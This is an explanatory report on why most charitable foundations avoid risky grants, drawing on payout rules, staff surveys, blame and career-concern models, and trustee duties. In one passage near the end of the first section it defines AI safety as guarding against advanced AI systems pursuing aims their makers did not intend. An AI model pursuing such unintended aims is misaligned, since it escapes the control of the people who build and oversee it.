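# Why most foundations avoid risky grants, and what lets some funders make them

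## What a foundation is and what risk means in a grant

A charitable foundation is a legally separate body that gives away money for charitable purposes. It usually starts with a donor, who gives it cash or shares and takes a tax deduction. The foundation invests this capital, called its endowment, and pays grants out of it. A board of trustees is legally responsible for the money and for the foundation's conduct. Larger foundations also employ program officers, who find and investigate possible grants and recommend some for approval. Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller gave foundations their modern form in the early twentieth century, with very broad purposes, self-governing trustees and a professional staff.

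Most foundations in the United States are private foundations, which get their money from one donor, family or company rather than from public appeals. They held about $1.87 trillion in financial assets at the end of 2025, according to Federal Reserve figures in FRED's *Nonprofit Organizations; Total Financial Assets Held by Private Foundations, Level* (2026). The Lilly Family School of Philanthropy's *The Giving USA 2026 Report Deserves a Closer Look* puts yearly giving at $117.15 billion by foundations and $394.2 billion by individuals. Many foundations are small. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, notes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that those with less than $1 million rarely have paid staff and almost never give more than $50,000 a year. At that size, the family usually does the work that program officers do at larger foundations.

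### The payout rule and the path of a grant

American law largely lets foundations choose their grants but sets a minimum on how much they must spend each year. Under the U.S. Code, that minimum is roughly 5 percent of the market value of a foundation's assets, excluding those it uses directly for its charitable work. A foundation with $1 billion invested therefore has to pay out about $50 million a year. Salaries and other running costs count towards that sum, as Reich pointed out in a 2013 Boston Review essay.

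Suppose the foundation pays out only $40 million, which is $10 million too little. Under the US tax rules described in the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, it owes a 30 percent tax on the missing $10 million for each year or part of a year that the shortfall remains, then a further 100 percent tax if it has not made up the shortfall within 90 days of a notice. A foundation that pays out more than required can carry the excess forward for five years.

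A foundation can meet the 5 percent spending rule with either safe or risky grants. Cohn (2026), in *Biggest foundations barely donate enough to charity*, reported that the biggest foundations only just exceed the 5 percent.

A grant at a large foundation typically begins with a proposal from a nonprofit, or with a program officer who goes looking for one. The officer studies the plan, talks to people who know the field and writes a recommendation. One or more senior people then approve it, and for large sums the trustees often vote. Some funders need fewer approvals. The Open Philanthropy Project, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, recommends grants for funding by Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Karnofsky called a grant "recommended"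 once an investigator had proposed it and he and Tuna had approved it. This fit his view that few people should decide.

### Who can dismiss whom

Program officers answer to a chief executive, who answers to the trustees, and the trustees can dismiss any of them. Usually nobody ranks above the trustees. Boards commonly choose their own new members, and the law does not require a seat for the public. The donor can sit on the board with relatives and friends. When Reich wrote in 2013, the Gates Foundation's board consisted of Bill and Melinda Gates, Bill Gates's father and the investor Warren Buffett. A state attorney general can take trustees to court for misusing charitable money, but a lawful grant that failed is not misuse.

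The same Boston Review essay retells a story from Mark Dowie's book *American Foundations* about the financier George Soros. In a dispute over priorities at one of the Soros foundations, Soros reportedly said, "This is my money. We will do it my way." A junior employee objected that about half of the money would have gone to the Treasury if Soros had not put it in a foundation, and the employee did not keep the job for long.

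Outsiders have even less control over a foundation. A company fails if nobody wants what it sells, and a politician whose spending angers voters can lose the next election, but a foundation has neither customers nor voters. The judge Richard Posner called the perpetual foundation "a completely irresponsible institution, answerable to nobody". The nonprofits a foundation funds know a great deal about its mistakes but seldom volunteer criticism because they hope for another grant.

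That is true of formal powers but probably too strong as a description of life inside a foundation. Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*, a reply to Reich, calls this notion of accountability unrealistic and compares foundations to federal judges. Voters can't remove those judges either, yet the Supreme Court has a reputation for following election results. Trustees also face pressure from colleagues, neighbours and newspapers. If that informal pressure is strong, a legally free foundation can still behave as if it had to answer to someone.

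### Four things that people call risk

When foundation staff call a grant risky, they may mean that the project could achieve nothing, do harm, embarrass the funder, or bring the funder legal or political trouble. One word serves for all of these because they often occur together, but a grant can carry one of these risks without the others.

The Gates Foundation's attempt to break up large American high schools into smaller ones looked respectable but achieved little. LaMarche describes it in *Democracy and the Donor Class*, drawing on a former foundation president's account. Over six years, the programme spent $2 billion and helped set up more than 2,600 schools, and many reformers and administrators came to see the idea as central. By 2008 the foundation had almost entirely abandoned it. Bill Gates conceded the next year that many of the schools "did not improve students' achievement in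 any significant way".

A project can do harm even when it reaches its goal. LaMarche also cites a 2007 *Los Angeles Times* article alleging that vaccination programmes funded by the Gates Foundation had told caregivers to ignore ailments that vaccines could not prevent. If so, a programme could vaccinate every child on its list and still leave some of them worse off. The allegation is contestable, and it did little visible damage to the funder's standing. A 2011 Gallup poll placed Gates among the ten most admired Americans.

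Embarrassment is a separate risk. On one historian's account, the philanthropist Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky (2016), in *Hits-based giving*, suggests that the government and other funders neglected this work because contraception was so controversial. A funder that stayed away to protect its reputation avoided a real danger to itself, but it also missed the chance to support a project that succeeded on a scale few grants match.

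A foundation can face political trouble before it makes any grants. When Rockefeller asked Congress for a federal charter for the Rockefeller Foundation, he met widespread criticism, though the foundation had no record yet. Critics objected to so much private power over public matters. Today, trouble can also arise over where money comes from. *House Republicans target tax-exempt groups with latest bills* (Cohn, 2026) reports on a hearing to advance bills that would make tax-exempt groups disclose foreign funding. Such a law could expose a project's backers even if the project succeeded.

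Practitioners classify risk in other ways. A chart by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a consultancy, lists six kinds (investment, operational, grant-making, political, reputational and innovation) and gives people with more authority responsibility for more of it. But who gets hurt matters most in explaining why foundations are cautious. When a project fails or does harm, the people it was meant to help suffer. Embarrassment and political trouble fall on the funder, and affect those people only if the funder later gives less or makes worse grants. So a foundation might pay for a laboratory study with a one-in-twenty chance of success and refuse to fund a birth-control clinic that is almost certain to work.

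### Expected value and risk aversion

The expected value of a grant is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Karnofsky's 2016 essay illustrates it with two imaginary grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent exactly 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. The expected value of the second is

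0.10 × 5,000 + 0.90 × 0 = 500 deaths prevented,

the same as the first. A funder that cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either.

If the long shot could save 6,000 lives instead of 5,000, its expected value would be 600 lives, compared with 500 for the sure thing. A funder that still chose the sure thing would be risk-averse, because it would give up 100 expected lives to make failure less likely. But a funder can decline a long shot without being risk-averse. If the second grant in Karnofsky's original pair also carried a 10 percent chance of causing 1,000 deaths, its expected value would drop to 400 lives, and any funder trying to maximize expected lives saved would turn it down.

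People have good reason to be risk-averse with their own money, since a second million improves a life less than the first did. That reason does not easily apply to Karnofsky's example, because the five-thousandth person saved has as much to lose as the first.

Size also helps, because a large foundation can spread its risk over many grants. Suppose a foundation makes 100 of the improved long shots, each independent of the others. Each has a 90 percent chance of failing, but the chance that all 100 fail is 0.9 to the hundredth power, or about 1 in 38,000. With only ten grants, the chance that all fail is 35 percent. On average, ten of the 100 succeed and prevent 60,000 deaths, where 100 sure things would have prevented 50,000. The foundation would still do worse than the sure things about a third of the time, because eight or fewer successes would prevent fewer than 50,000 deaths.

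Funders don't know the probabilities of a real grant's outcomes, and Karnofsky says that a precise estimate is often impossible. This makes it hard for outsiders to prove that a foundation is risk-averse. A foundation with a long list of safe grants may be giving up expected value, or it may have considered riskier grants and correctly judged them to be bad.

### Why foundations ought to be good at this

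Reich, a critic of large-scale philanthropy, makes the best-known case for foundations as risk-takers in *Just Giving*. Reich regards such philanthropy as an exercise of private power that taxpayers subsidise, and asks what could justify it in a democracy. The answer, as the Stanford Social Innovation Review article sets it out, is "discovery". A democratic government may want to improve schools but not know whether universal preschool, fairer school finance or online learning would do most good. Finding out requires experiments, some of which must fail. Elected officials struggle to run them because voters punish waste and want results before the next election, and companies have impatient shareholders. A foundation has no voters or shareholders to satisfy, and its endowment lets it wait decades for results.

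Successful experiments then "audition", in Reich's word, for adoption by the state. Carnegie paid for more than 1,500 public libraries between 1911 and 1917, provided the towns also contributed, usually 10 percent a year. After the grants stopped, citizens wanted the libraries enough to make their towns take them over.

Karnofsky reaches a similar conclusion by asking what philanthropists can do better than other institutions. They have less money than governments or investors, but nobody expects them to earn a return, and they have far fewer people to convince. This lets them back ideas that are at a very early stage, that may take many decades to produce results, or that only someone with deep knowledge would recognise as important.

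The two arguments differ on what the experiments are for. Reich means experiments in social policy that a democratic public can later adopt. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, argued for a wider role in a July 2026 debate with Reich, Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* (Coefficient Giving funds the magazine). Berger pointed out that the people who would gain most from a malaria vaccine cannot vote in American elections and have too little money to interest drug companies. Reich answered that lasting solutions still need a working state in the country concerned. They agree on the narrower point that foundations are free to take risks that others are not.

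Yet people who know foundations well keep describing them as timid. Edwin Embree, a foundation leader, titled a 1949 article on the subject "Timid Billions". LaMarche, who spent 15 years at two of the world's largest foundations, observed that foundations don't have to win elections or please shareholders and customers, but that "courageous risk-taking is not what most people associate with foundations". These are insiders' judgements rather than measurements, though there are also surveys of the field. Reich accepts that the critics may be right. He presents the discovery argument as a standard for foundations and doesn't claim that they meet it.

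Freedom from customers and voters removes a penalty for failing but doesn't reward foundations for taking risks, which may partly explain why most avoid risky grants. A company that never takes a chance may lose its market to one that does, whereas a foundation that makes dull grants for a century keeps its endowment and its tax exemption.

Karnofsky calls the opposite policy hits-based giving, which means accepting many failed grants for the sake of a few very large successes. It is modeled on venture capital, where a handful of investments can pay for all the rest. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would support work more than 90 percent likely to fail if the expected value was high enough, and did not expect to justify every such grant fully in writing. Berger said in 2026 that perhaps 1 percent of the bets might produce the value of a whole portfolio. Besides the pill, Karnofsky's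 examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's research on crop yields, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution in farming. Such cases prove that hits happen, but not how many failures a funder must pay for to get one, and LaMarche complains that the same list of philanthropy's greatest successes appears again and again. Funders who follow this policy can still make safer grants. Coefficient Giving, which directed over $1 billion in 2025, is also among the largest funders of the thoroughly studied charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends.

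AI safety is one field that has received risky grants. It covers research and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either through misuse or because a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. A few donors began funding it when it had little evidence to support it and sounded strange to most outsiders, so their grants can be used to test ideas about what lets a funder take such risks.

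## How cautious foundations are

The claim that foundations are timid rests mostly on insiders' impressions. Real grants seldom show whether it is true, because nobody knows how likely they were to succeed, but a questionnaire can describe hypothetical grants and state their odds.

### What one foundation's staff chose

In *Applications of Behavioral Economics in Philanthropy*, Ettinger and Ettinger (2015) put 18 questions to 73 employees of a large American foundation. In their Stanford Social Innovation Review article about the survey, they give the number as 70, of whom 32 made grants. They do not name the foundation, but the questionnaire includes a question about which "Trust department" people work in, and John R. Ettinger was chief executive of the Helmsley Charitable Trust. The employees may therefore have been answering their own boss, though anonymously.

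Two of the questions measured risk aversion directly. In one, employees chose between a coin toss to win $1,000 for themselves and a smaller sum for certain. In the other, they chose between a grant with a 50 percent chance of helping 1,000 households and a grant certain to help fewer. The expected value of the gamble was $500 in the first question and 500 households helped in the second. The table shows the share of staff who chose the gamble as the certain option increased.

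| Sure alternative (dollars or households) | Gambled with their own money | Gambled with a grant |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 56% | 84% |
| 350 | 50% | 80% |
| 450 | 33% | 61% |
| 500 | 17% | 23% |
| 550 | 14% | 13% |
| 650 | 8% | 9% |

The row for 450 is more informative, because someone who takes a sure 500 gives up nothing on average. Two thirds of the staff preferred a certain $450 to the coin toss, but only 39 percent preferred a certain 450 households to the risky grant. Staff were risk-averse about grants, but less so than about their own money. The Ettingers estimate that they would typically give up $150 of an expected $500 (30 percent) to avoid gambling with their own money, and about 40 of an expected 500 households (8 percent) to avoid gambling with a grant.

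The Ettingers suggest that staff may be bolder because the money belongs to someone else, or because they believe philanthropy is supposed to take risks. Either way, the result doesn't fit the idea that employees become timid when given a grant budget, at least in a survey, where failure has no consequences for them. Grantmaking staff also answered much like colleagues in finance and other support jobs, but with only 30 to 40 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

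Staff did become wary once failure was more likely than success. About 90 percent would make a $1 million grant with a 70 percent chance of succeeding, 53 percent would make it at even odds, and 11 percent at 30 percent. Few of them would support Karnofsky's policy of backing work that is more than 90 percent likely to fail. Still, refusing a grant with a 30 percent chance of success doesn't prove risk aversion, because such a grant is a poor use of money if success would achieve little.

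Other answers are evidence against the common claim that foundation staff avoid whatever is unlikely to work. The Ettingers asked staff how much of a $10 million budget they would put into drug research at various odds of success. At a 5 percent chance, the average was $1.04 million, which is 35 percent above the straight line that best fits all the answers. The Ettingers compare this to buying lottery tickets and warn that staff may overfund long shots. Their benchmark is weak, because the line comes from the staff's own answers and not from what the drug would be worth, but the result still doesn't fit the common claim. Three quarters of staff also preferred a set of grants with many successes and some outright failures to one where most grants achieved only a little.

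### Losses, past spending and regret

Prospect theory, developed by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, predicts that people will settle for a sure gain but gamble to avoid a loss. The staff broadly followed that pattern with their own money. The Ettingers randomly split the staff into two groups and gave each group a different version of five questions. When the wording of a personal gamble included "losing $500", 58 percent took it. When the wording of the same gamble included "ending up with $1500" instead, only 27 percent did. On a grant question, staff who saw bad results described as losses were slightly less willing to go ahead, averaging 3.74 on a five-point scale compared with 4.03 for the other group. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in five.

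The split groups also considered a project on which the foundation had already spent $1 million, in one group's version, or $15 million, in the other's, with the same prospects from then on. At a 30 percent chance of success, 28 percent of the $1 million group would put in more, compared with 46 percent of the $15 million group. At even odds the figures were 76 and 88 percent, and at better odds the gap almost vanished. The Ettingers see signs of the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people let money they can't recover sway their next decision. But none of these differences was statistically significant, and the Ettingers admit that the larger project also offered a larger prize, which is a sound reason to continue. A different question gave the opposite result, with staff who had already put $10 million into a disappointing grantee less willing to add $5 million than staff who had never funded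 it.

To study regret, the Ettingers described two program officers who each end up with a failed grant and a missed success. Sarah drops a grantee that later succeeds and backs one that fails, while Alice stays with a grantee that fails and passes up one that succeeds. Of 37 respondents, 25 expected Sarah to feel worse. In the other version of the question, 33 of 35 thought a failed gamble would hurt a habitually careful officer more than one who often took risks. The Ettingers infer a possible bias towards doing nothing, which outsiders would struggle to detect because grants that are never made leave little trace. However, the respondents were guessing how imaginary colleagues would feel, so their answers don't show that regret changes what a foundation funds.

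Together with the sunk-cost answers, this made the Ettingers worry that foundations could be too hesitant at the start and too stubborn later.

### Funders who do not ask what could go wrong

The Open Road Alliance, itself a funder, studied more than one foundation. *Foundations Don't Know What They're Risking* (Winkelstein and Whelpton, 2017) describes three pieces of its research. Winkelstein ran the Alliance, and Whelpton was a managing director at Arabella Advisors, a consultancy that worked with the Alliance.

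In 2016 the Alliance commissioned a search of fifteen years of American writing on risk in philanthropy, which found 72 titles. Twenty-six dealt with how much risk a funder should be willing to take, and 21 with ways of reducing it. Apart from the Alliance's own survey, nobody had published data or a quantitative evaluation.

For that survey, interviewers telephoned 200 funders and 200 nonprofits in 2015. They asked about unforeseen events that left a project needing more money, excluding large natural disasters and humanitarian crises. Roughly one project in five had such an event. Yet 76 percent of the funders said they did not ask applicants about risks, and only 17 percent set money aside for emergencies. More than 60 percent said they had the cash and staff to respond, and most approved requests for extra money. When funders refused, nonprofits reported that 16 percent of the projects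 ended, while funders guessed 10 percent.

These figures are estimates from memory. The interviewers dialled 9,216 organisations to complete 400 interviews, and could not calculate a response rate. Funders may also hear about only some problems, since just 52 percent of nonprofits felt comfortable discussing possible problems after receiving a grant.

Even taken at face value, the answers don't describe funders who fear failure, because such funders would ask what might go wrong before making a grant. Winkelstein and Whelpton complain that funders talk about taking risks but do little to assess or manage them. They don't think philanthropists consciously avoid risk. A foundation that never asks about the odds can't be deliberately giving up expected value for safety, though it could still end up with a safe set of grants through habit.

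In 2016 the Alliance and Arabella also asked more than 100 foundations and nonprofits for their written policies on risk. Fifteen replied, sending 19 documents in all. Ten of these covered only financial risk, five covered only the risk that a project would fall short of its aims, and four covered both. Only two foundations sent documents that directly addressed whether the work would succeed. The organizations that didn't reply may have had no such policies, or may not have wanted to share them.

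### Whether private money fills gaps in science

The grants funders make are better evidence of how cautious they are than what they tell interviewers. If foundations and donors use their freedom, their money should go to places that governments neglect. Murray (2013), in *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities*, looked for this pattern at leading universities, where philanthropy supplies almost 30 percent of research money.

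Murray begins with two gifts. Paul Allen and Nathan Myhrvold, both formerly of Microsoft, gave over $30 million for a telescope array to search for signals from other civilisations, a controversial project that had trouble keeping public funding. David Koch gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $100 million for cancer research, a field that already had ample support from government and industry.

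Koch's gift was the more typical. Murray compared individuals' gifts of more than $10 million between 2005 and 2011 with federal funding in 2008. Translational research, which applies knowledge to practical problems such as treating a disease, received 73 percent of the private money and 56 percent of the federal money. Medicine alone received 57 percent of the gifts, compared with 35 percent of federal funds. The physical sciences, with mathematics and computing, received 4 percent of the gifts and 14 percent of federal funds. Seven of the ten foundations that gave these universities the most also concentrated on translational work. Murray concludes that most patrons add to fields that are already well funded.

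Some funders have been less cautious. The Gates Foundation transformed the funding of malaria research, which others had neglected. After the Bush administration restricted federal support for embryonic stem cell research in 2001, private donors gave more than $40 million to such work at Harvard. Conn, Cowhey and colleagues (2025), in *Science Philanthropy's Implications for American Leadership in Innovation*, are more positive than Murray about philanthropy and credit it with making American research more creative and effective.

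Murray's figures are good evidence that donors favor popular fields, but a popular field can contain very risky projects, such as a cancer laboratory's work on an idea that will almost certainly fail. People also give to medicine because they or their relatives fall ill, which has nothing to do with fear of failure. The 73 percent comes from individuals' gifts rather than foundation grants, so program officers and approval procedures probably didn't steer the money towards medicine.

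### Grants that give up control

Some funders make unrestricted grants, also called general operating support, which a nonprofit can spend on whatever its mission requires. When such a grant runs for two years or more, the funder gives up a good deal of control and can't easily withdraw, so a shortage of these longer grants might be a sign of caution.

*New Attitudes, Old Practices* (Buteau, Marotta and colleagues, 2020) found that only 12.4 percent of grants in the ten years before the pandemic were both multiyear and unrestricted, though 57 percent were multiyear and 21 percent were unrestricted. The figures came from grantee reports collected by the Center for Effective Philanthropy, a nonprofit that studies funders. To find out why so few grants were both, the researchers surveyed 168 foundation chief executives and 105 program officers. Most of the chief executives said they wanted to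 give more grants of this kind. The researchers could find no major obstacle, and concluded that most leaders had not thought the change important enough or suited to their approach. Among nonprofit leaders, 29 percent blamed foundations' lack of trust and wish to keep control.

Unrestricted money has since become more common, but surveys differ on how much. *Flexible, Reliable Funding* (2025), based on a survey of funders by Grantmakers for Effective Organizations, puts the median share of grant budgets given without restrictions at 38 percent, up from 20 percent in 2017. The Center for Effective Philanthropy compared what grantees of 61 funders reported before and after 2020 and found only slightly more unrestricted support. The surveys cover different funders and years, which may explain much of the gap. Funders may also describe their own practices too favorably, a problem that *Attitudes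 and Practices Concerning Effective Philanthropy* (Ostrower 2004) noted in its own survey of foundations. In the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Mounting Pressure* (2025), 42 percent of foundations said they were making more unrestricted grants than before 2025, and 28 percent said the same of multiyear grants.

Most foundations still don't make grants that are both unrestricted and multiyear. According to Smith (2026), in *From Belief to Practice*, 80 percent of foundations surveyed by the association Exponent Philanthropy made unrestricted grants for a single year, and 32 percent made them for longer. The longer grants averaged nearly $68,000 over three years, compared with about $51,000 for a single-year grant. Smith attributes foundations' hesitation mainly to annual budgets, worries about the economy and habit.

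Multiyear general operating support is a weak measure of a foundation's willingness to fail. Exponent Philanthropy's *How are lean funders using multiyear general operating support?* notes that funders often reserve these grants for trusted partners, so the grant that looks boldest may go to the organisation the funder considers safest. A funder that backs ideas unlikely to succeed, meanwhile, has a good reason to fund them one year at a time, so that it can stop if they fail.

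In a survey with 227 responses for the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Foundation Governance Today* (2026), 20 percent of foundation leaders said their board's tolerance for risk needed to change. But the risks they discussed included lawsuits and government intervention during the political turmoil of 2025, and a board that fears those can still tolerate a failed experiment.

### How strong the case is

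A foundation's failure rate does not by itself show how cautious it is. If a foundation reports that 95 of its last 100 grants succeeded, it may have chosen only safe projects. But its staff may also know their fields well enough to recognize good projects that everyone else thinks are unlikely to succeed, or its goals may have been so vague, such as "raising awareness", that hardly any grant could fail. A high failure rate is no easier to interpret, since careless funders also fail often.

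The reported rate may also be wrong. In a survey of 119 foundation chief executives, 37 percent hesitated to share information about failures and 34 percent felt pressure from their board to withhold it (*One Third of Foundation CEOs Are Reluctant to Disclose Failures, Report Says*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2018).

A proper test would need records of the proposals a foundation rejected as well as those it funded, with estimates made at the time of their odds of success and their value. A researcher could then check whether the foundation repeatedly rejected proposals with a higher expected value than the ones it funded. None of the studies above had such records.

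It is also unclear which foundations a general claim should cover. Ostrower surveyed 1,192 foundations with paid staff and found differences so large that she thought totals for the whole field would mislead. For example, 91 percent of corporate foundations considered a narrow focus very important to their effectiveness, compared with 28 percent of community foundations, which serve a particular place. Her survey excluded most American foundations, because they have no staff.

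The evidence that foundations are generally risk-averse is therefore weaker than the popularity of the claim suggests. The only direct measurement comes from one foundation, where staff making hypothetical choices gave up a little expected value for safety. Real giving does favour established fields and grants that keep the funder in control. Caution could explain this, but so could a commitment to an established cause, such as curing cancer, or the habit of reusing old grant forms. Most foundations plausibly avoid projects that will probably fail, but nobody has shown that they lose much expected value by doing so. If some foundations are much more cautious than the Ettingers' respondents, the reason is probably less the temperament of their staff than what happens to staff when a real grant goes wrong.

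## How blame shapes the choices of staff and trustees

When a grant fails, the foundation's files show who recommended it. But if a program officer turns down a project that would have succeeded, the mistake usually goes unnoticed. The project may never happen, or it may succeed years later with someone else's money, when few people at the foundation remember the proposal. Officers can therefore expect blame for backing a bad project but not for rejecting a good one, though both mistakes hurt the people the foundation wants to help.

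### A model of credit and blame

Suppose an officer gets 1 unit of credit for a routine success, 1 unit of blame for a visible failure and H units of credit for a hit. The officer can recommend either a grant that is certain to succeed, which brings 1 unit, or a long shot with a 10 percent chance of a hit. On average, the long shot brings

0.1 × H − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1H − 0.9.

Suppose a program officer must choose between a routine grant that is sure to succeed and a long shot with a 10 percent chance of success. If a failure brings as much blame as a routine success brings credit, the officer gains from choosing the long shot only if its success would bring more than 19 times the credit of a routine one. Yet the long shot does more good on average if its success would do more than 10 times as much good. If credit is proportional to the good done, the officer will turn down a long shot whose success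 is worth 15 routine successes, although it would do 50 percent more good on average.

With B units of blame instead of 1, the officer needs H to be more than 10 + 9B.

| Blame for a failure (B) | Credit the officer needs for a hit (H) | Expected value the long shot needs, compared with the sure grant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | equal |
| 0.5 | 14.5 | 1.45 times |
| 1 | 19 | 1.9 times |
| 2 | 28 | 2.8 times |
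| 5 | 55 | 5.5 times |

The gap closes only when blame falls to zero, but moderate blame has a limited effect. Whatever its odds of success, the risky grant never needs more than 1 + B times the expected value of the sure grant to be chosen, where B is the level of blame. If B is 1, blame can't prevent a risky grant with more than twice the expected value of the sure one.

In a 2020 Stanford Social Innovation Review article, Paul Brest and Mark Wolfson describe a foundation with $10 million to spend on a new strain of Ebola. Protective suits would certainly save 50,000 lives, while vaccine research has a 10 percent chance of saving a million, 20 times as many. An officer facing blame of 1 would narrowly choose the vaccine research. At blame of 2, the officer would choose the suits, even though they would save 50,000 fewer lives on average.

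That calculation is generous in assuming that the officer would get 20 times as much credit for the vaccine, because scientists, drug companies and other funders would all claim a share, and the success might come after the officer had left. If a success brings only 5 units of credit, the long shot is worth 0.5 to the officer even with no blame for failure, which is less than the sure grant. A foundation that stops punishing failure but gives little credit for large successes will still get safe recommendations.

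The model doesn't account for the officer's conscience. An officer who cares about the lives at stake as well as the credit will accept more grants that are likely to fail than the model predicts. This may be why the staff the Ettingers surveyed gave up so little expected value when they faced no consequences.

### Defensive decisions

The best evidence that people protect themselves in this way comes from outside philanthropy. *C. Y. A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration and asked how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been "defensive", meaning that they chose an option that was safer for themselves over the one that was best for the organisation. The average was 2.5. Eighty percent admitted to at least one, and 17 percent said at least half were defensive.

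Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams looked for the causes of a failure instead of someone to blame. The correlation was moderate (−0.31), and both measures came from the same questionnaire, so it does not prove that blame caused the decisions. In a later experiment, which gives better evidence of cause, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025, *Coping with uncertainty*) gave 315 managers in a large organisation imagined scenarios. The managers made more defensive choices when the scenario described both a team in which it was unsafe to admit mistakes and a leader who did not seem authentic. An authentic leader was enough to offset the effect of the unsafe team.

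The German managers' own examples were often about relationships at work rather than failure. Thirty-five percent concerned avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, such as by keeping a bad senior manager in place, and 19 percent concerned pressure from superiors. Few managers worried much about legal consequences. If foundations are similar, an officer may drop an unusual proposal just to avoid an argument in a staff meeting.

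Regret, which the Ettingers' survey also covered, could deter staff and trustees from risky grants even if no one else would blame them. Brest and Wolfson point out that someone who chooses to save a smaller number of lives for sure may never think about the larger number a gamble could have saved, whereas someone whose gamble fails is likely to think about the lives the sure option would have saved. This explanation assumes that people seldom find out what they missed, and funders don't find out for most of the proposals they reject.

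### Career concerns and copying

Workers care about what employers will think of their ability, which economists call a career concern. In Bengt Holmström's model, nobody knows for certain how able a worker is, and the labour market judges from what it can observe. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) follows Holmström in assuming that people care only about this judgement.

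Career concerns alone don't necessarily lead to heavy blame. Suppose half of all program officers are able and 15 percent of their long shots succeed, compared with 5 percent for the other half. Onlookers who know these odds and see one long shot fail should lower their estimate of the chance that the officer is able from 50 to 47 percent. If they see one succeed, they should raise the estimate to 75 percent. Failures are nine times as common as successes, so on average the officer's reputation doesn't change. An officer who dislikes uncertainty might still avoid the gamble, but onlookers would blame the officer heavily for a failed long shot only if they didn't know the odds or ignored them.

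Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in an earlier article also called *Herd Behavior and Investment*, used career concerns to explain why managers copy one another even against their own information. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart or dumb, and neither knows which type they are. Smart managers receive useful private information, while dumb ones receive noise that looks just like it. The market sees both decisions and learns whether the investment was good.

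Scharfstein and Stein also assumed that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes, because they see parts of the same truth. Agreeing with another manager therefore suggests ability, even when both are wrong. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in lecture slides on *Reputational Herding*, sums up the appeal of copying as "Share the blame".

Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that managers can copy one another even without that last assumption. Suppose everyone gives a project a 55 percent chance of success, and each officer's private judgement is right 65 percent of the time. The first officer judges the project favourably and funds it, which raises the chance to 69 percent. A second officer, at another foundation, privately thinks the project is bad. The two opinions cancel out, returning the chance to 55 percent. The second officer still funds it, because success is more likely than failure and the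 officer wants to look like a good predictor. If a failure would lose much more than a success would gain, the second foundation has wasted its money.

Under the same assumptions, if a project starts with a 10 percent chance of success, a favourable judgement from the same officer raises it to only 17 percent. The project will still probably fail, so an officer who wants to predict outcomes correctly turns it down, however much good it could do, because onlookers in this model reward only correct predictions.

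Copying can also be sensible. Ottaviani and Sørensen distinguish reputational herding from following others because their earlier decisions contain real information. A foundation that follows a respected funder into a new field may trust that funder's research, though outsiders will find it hard to tell this trust from fear of blame.

### Whether foundations fit these theories

Program officers have careers to protect, as Allen Smart, a former vice president of programs at the Kate B. Reynolds Charitable Trust, argues in the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy's *Two ways that grantmakers can encourage more risk-taking among leaders and staff*. Foundation jobs are scarce, well paid and rewarding, and few people leave them willingly. Smart thinks this risk to staff careers may be the strongest influence on what foundations do, though he gives no figures on how often people lose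 a job or miss a promotion over a failed grant.

Job security could make officers either more or less cautious. If foundations rarely dismiss anyone, officers have little to fear from one bad grant. But an officer who does lose a job will struggle to find another like it, so even a small risk of dismissal may matter. The theories also assume that potential employers watch each decision. Because officers seldom change employers, they probably care more about what their current chief executive and board think than about what other foundations think.

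The models' assumption about feedback fits foundations less well. In the models, onlookers can find out whether an investment was good even if the manager declined it. Foundations seldom learn what became of rejected projects, so refusing a project is safer than in the models. They may also wait a decade or more for the results of a grant they make. This delay protects an officer from blame for the final result, but it also delays credit, and some failures, such as a grantee running out of money, show up long before any success could.

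Evidence from stock analysts, who get feedback faster than foundation staff do, suggests that reputation can also make people bolder. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* compares analysts who won awards with runners-up of similar ability, and its results support a model in which people with high reputations copy others less. Reputation gives them confidence in their own judgement and some protection if they are wrong. A foundation officer with a few known successes might likewise be freer to back a strange project than a new colleague, although nobody has run the same comparison at foundations.

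### What trustees owe the foundation

Trustees have no employer to please, but they have legal duties. In American law, the duty of care requires them to inform themselves and to decide in good faith, with the prudence of a reasonable person in their position. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the foundation's interests before their own. They must also keep to its charitable purposes. The details vary by state, but none of these duties requires a grant to succeed. Courts generally look at how a board made its decision rather than at the result, so trustees who carefully study a grant with a 10 percent chance of success and approve it for good reasons have little to fear from these duties.

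Under a separate federal rule, foundations can owe a tax on "jeopardizing investments", which Brest and Wolfson quote the tax authorities as defining as those that show "a lack of reasonable business care and prudence". The rule covers how a foundation invests its endowment and does not apply to ordinary grants, but trustees used to guarding the endowment might carry the same caution into their grantmaking. Brest and Wolfson regret the rule's effect even on investments, since a foundation that took more financial risk could expect to have more money for saving lives, but they advise foundations to consult a lawyer before taking such risks.

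The Social Change Nest's *How to Talk to Your Board About Risk*, a guide for foundation staff, says that board members rightly focus on fiduciary duty, protecting assets and avoiding bad press. The law requires trustees to take care of the foundation's assets but has no general rule against attracting bad press. A trustee can reasonably protect a reputation that helps the foundation do its work, but this is a judgement about usefulness, and the board is free to decide otherwise.

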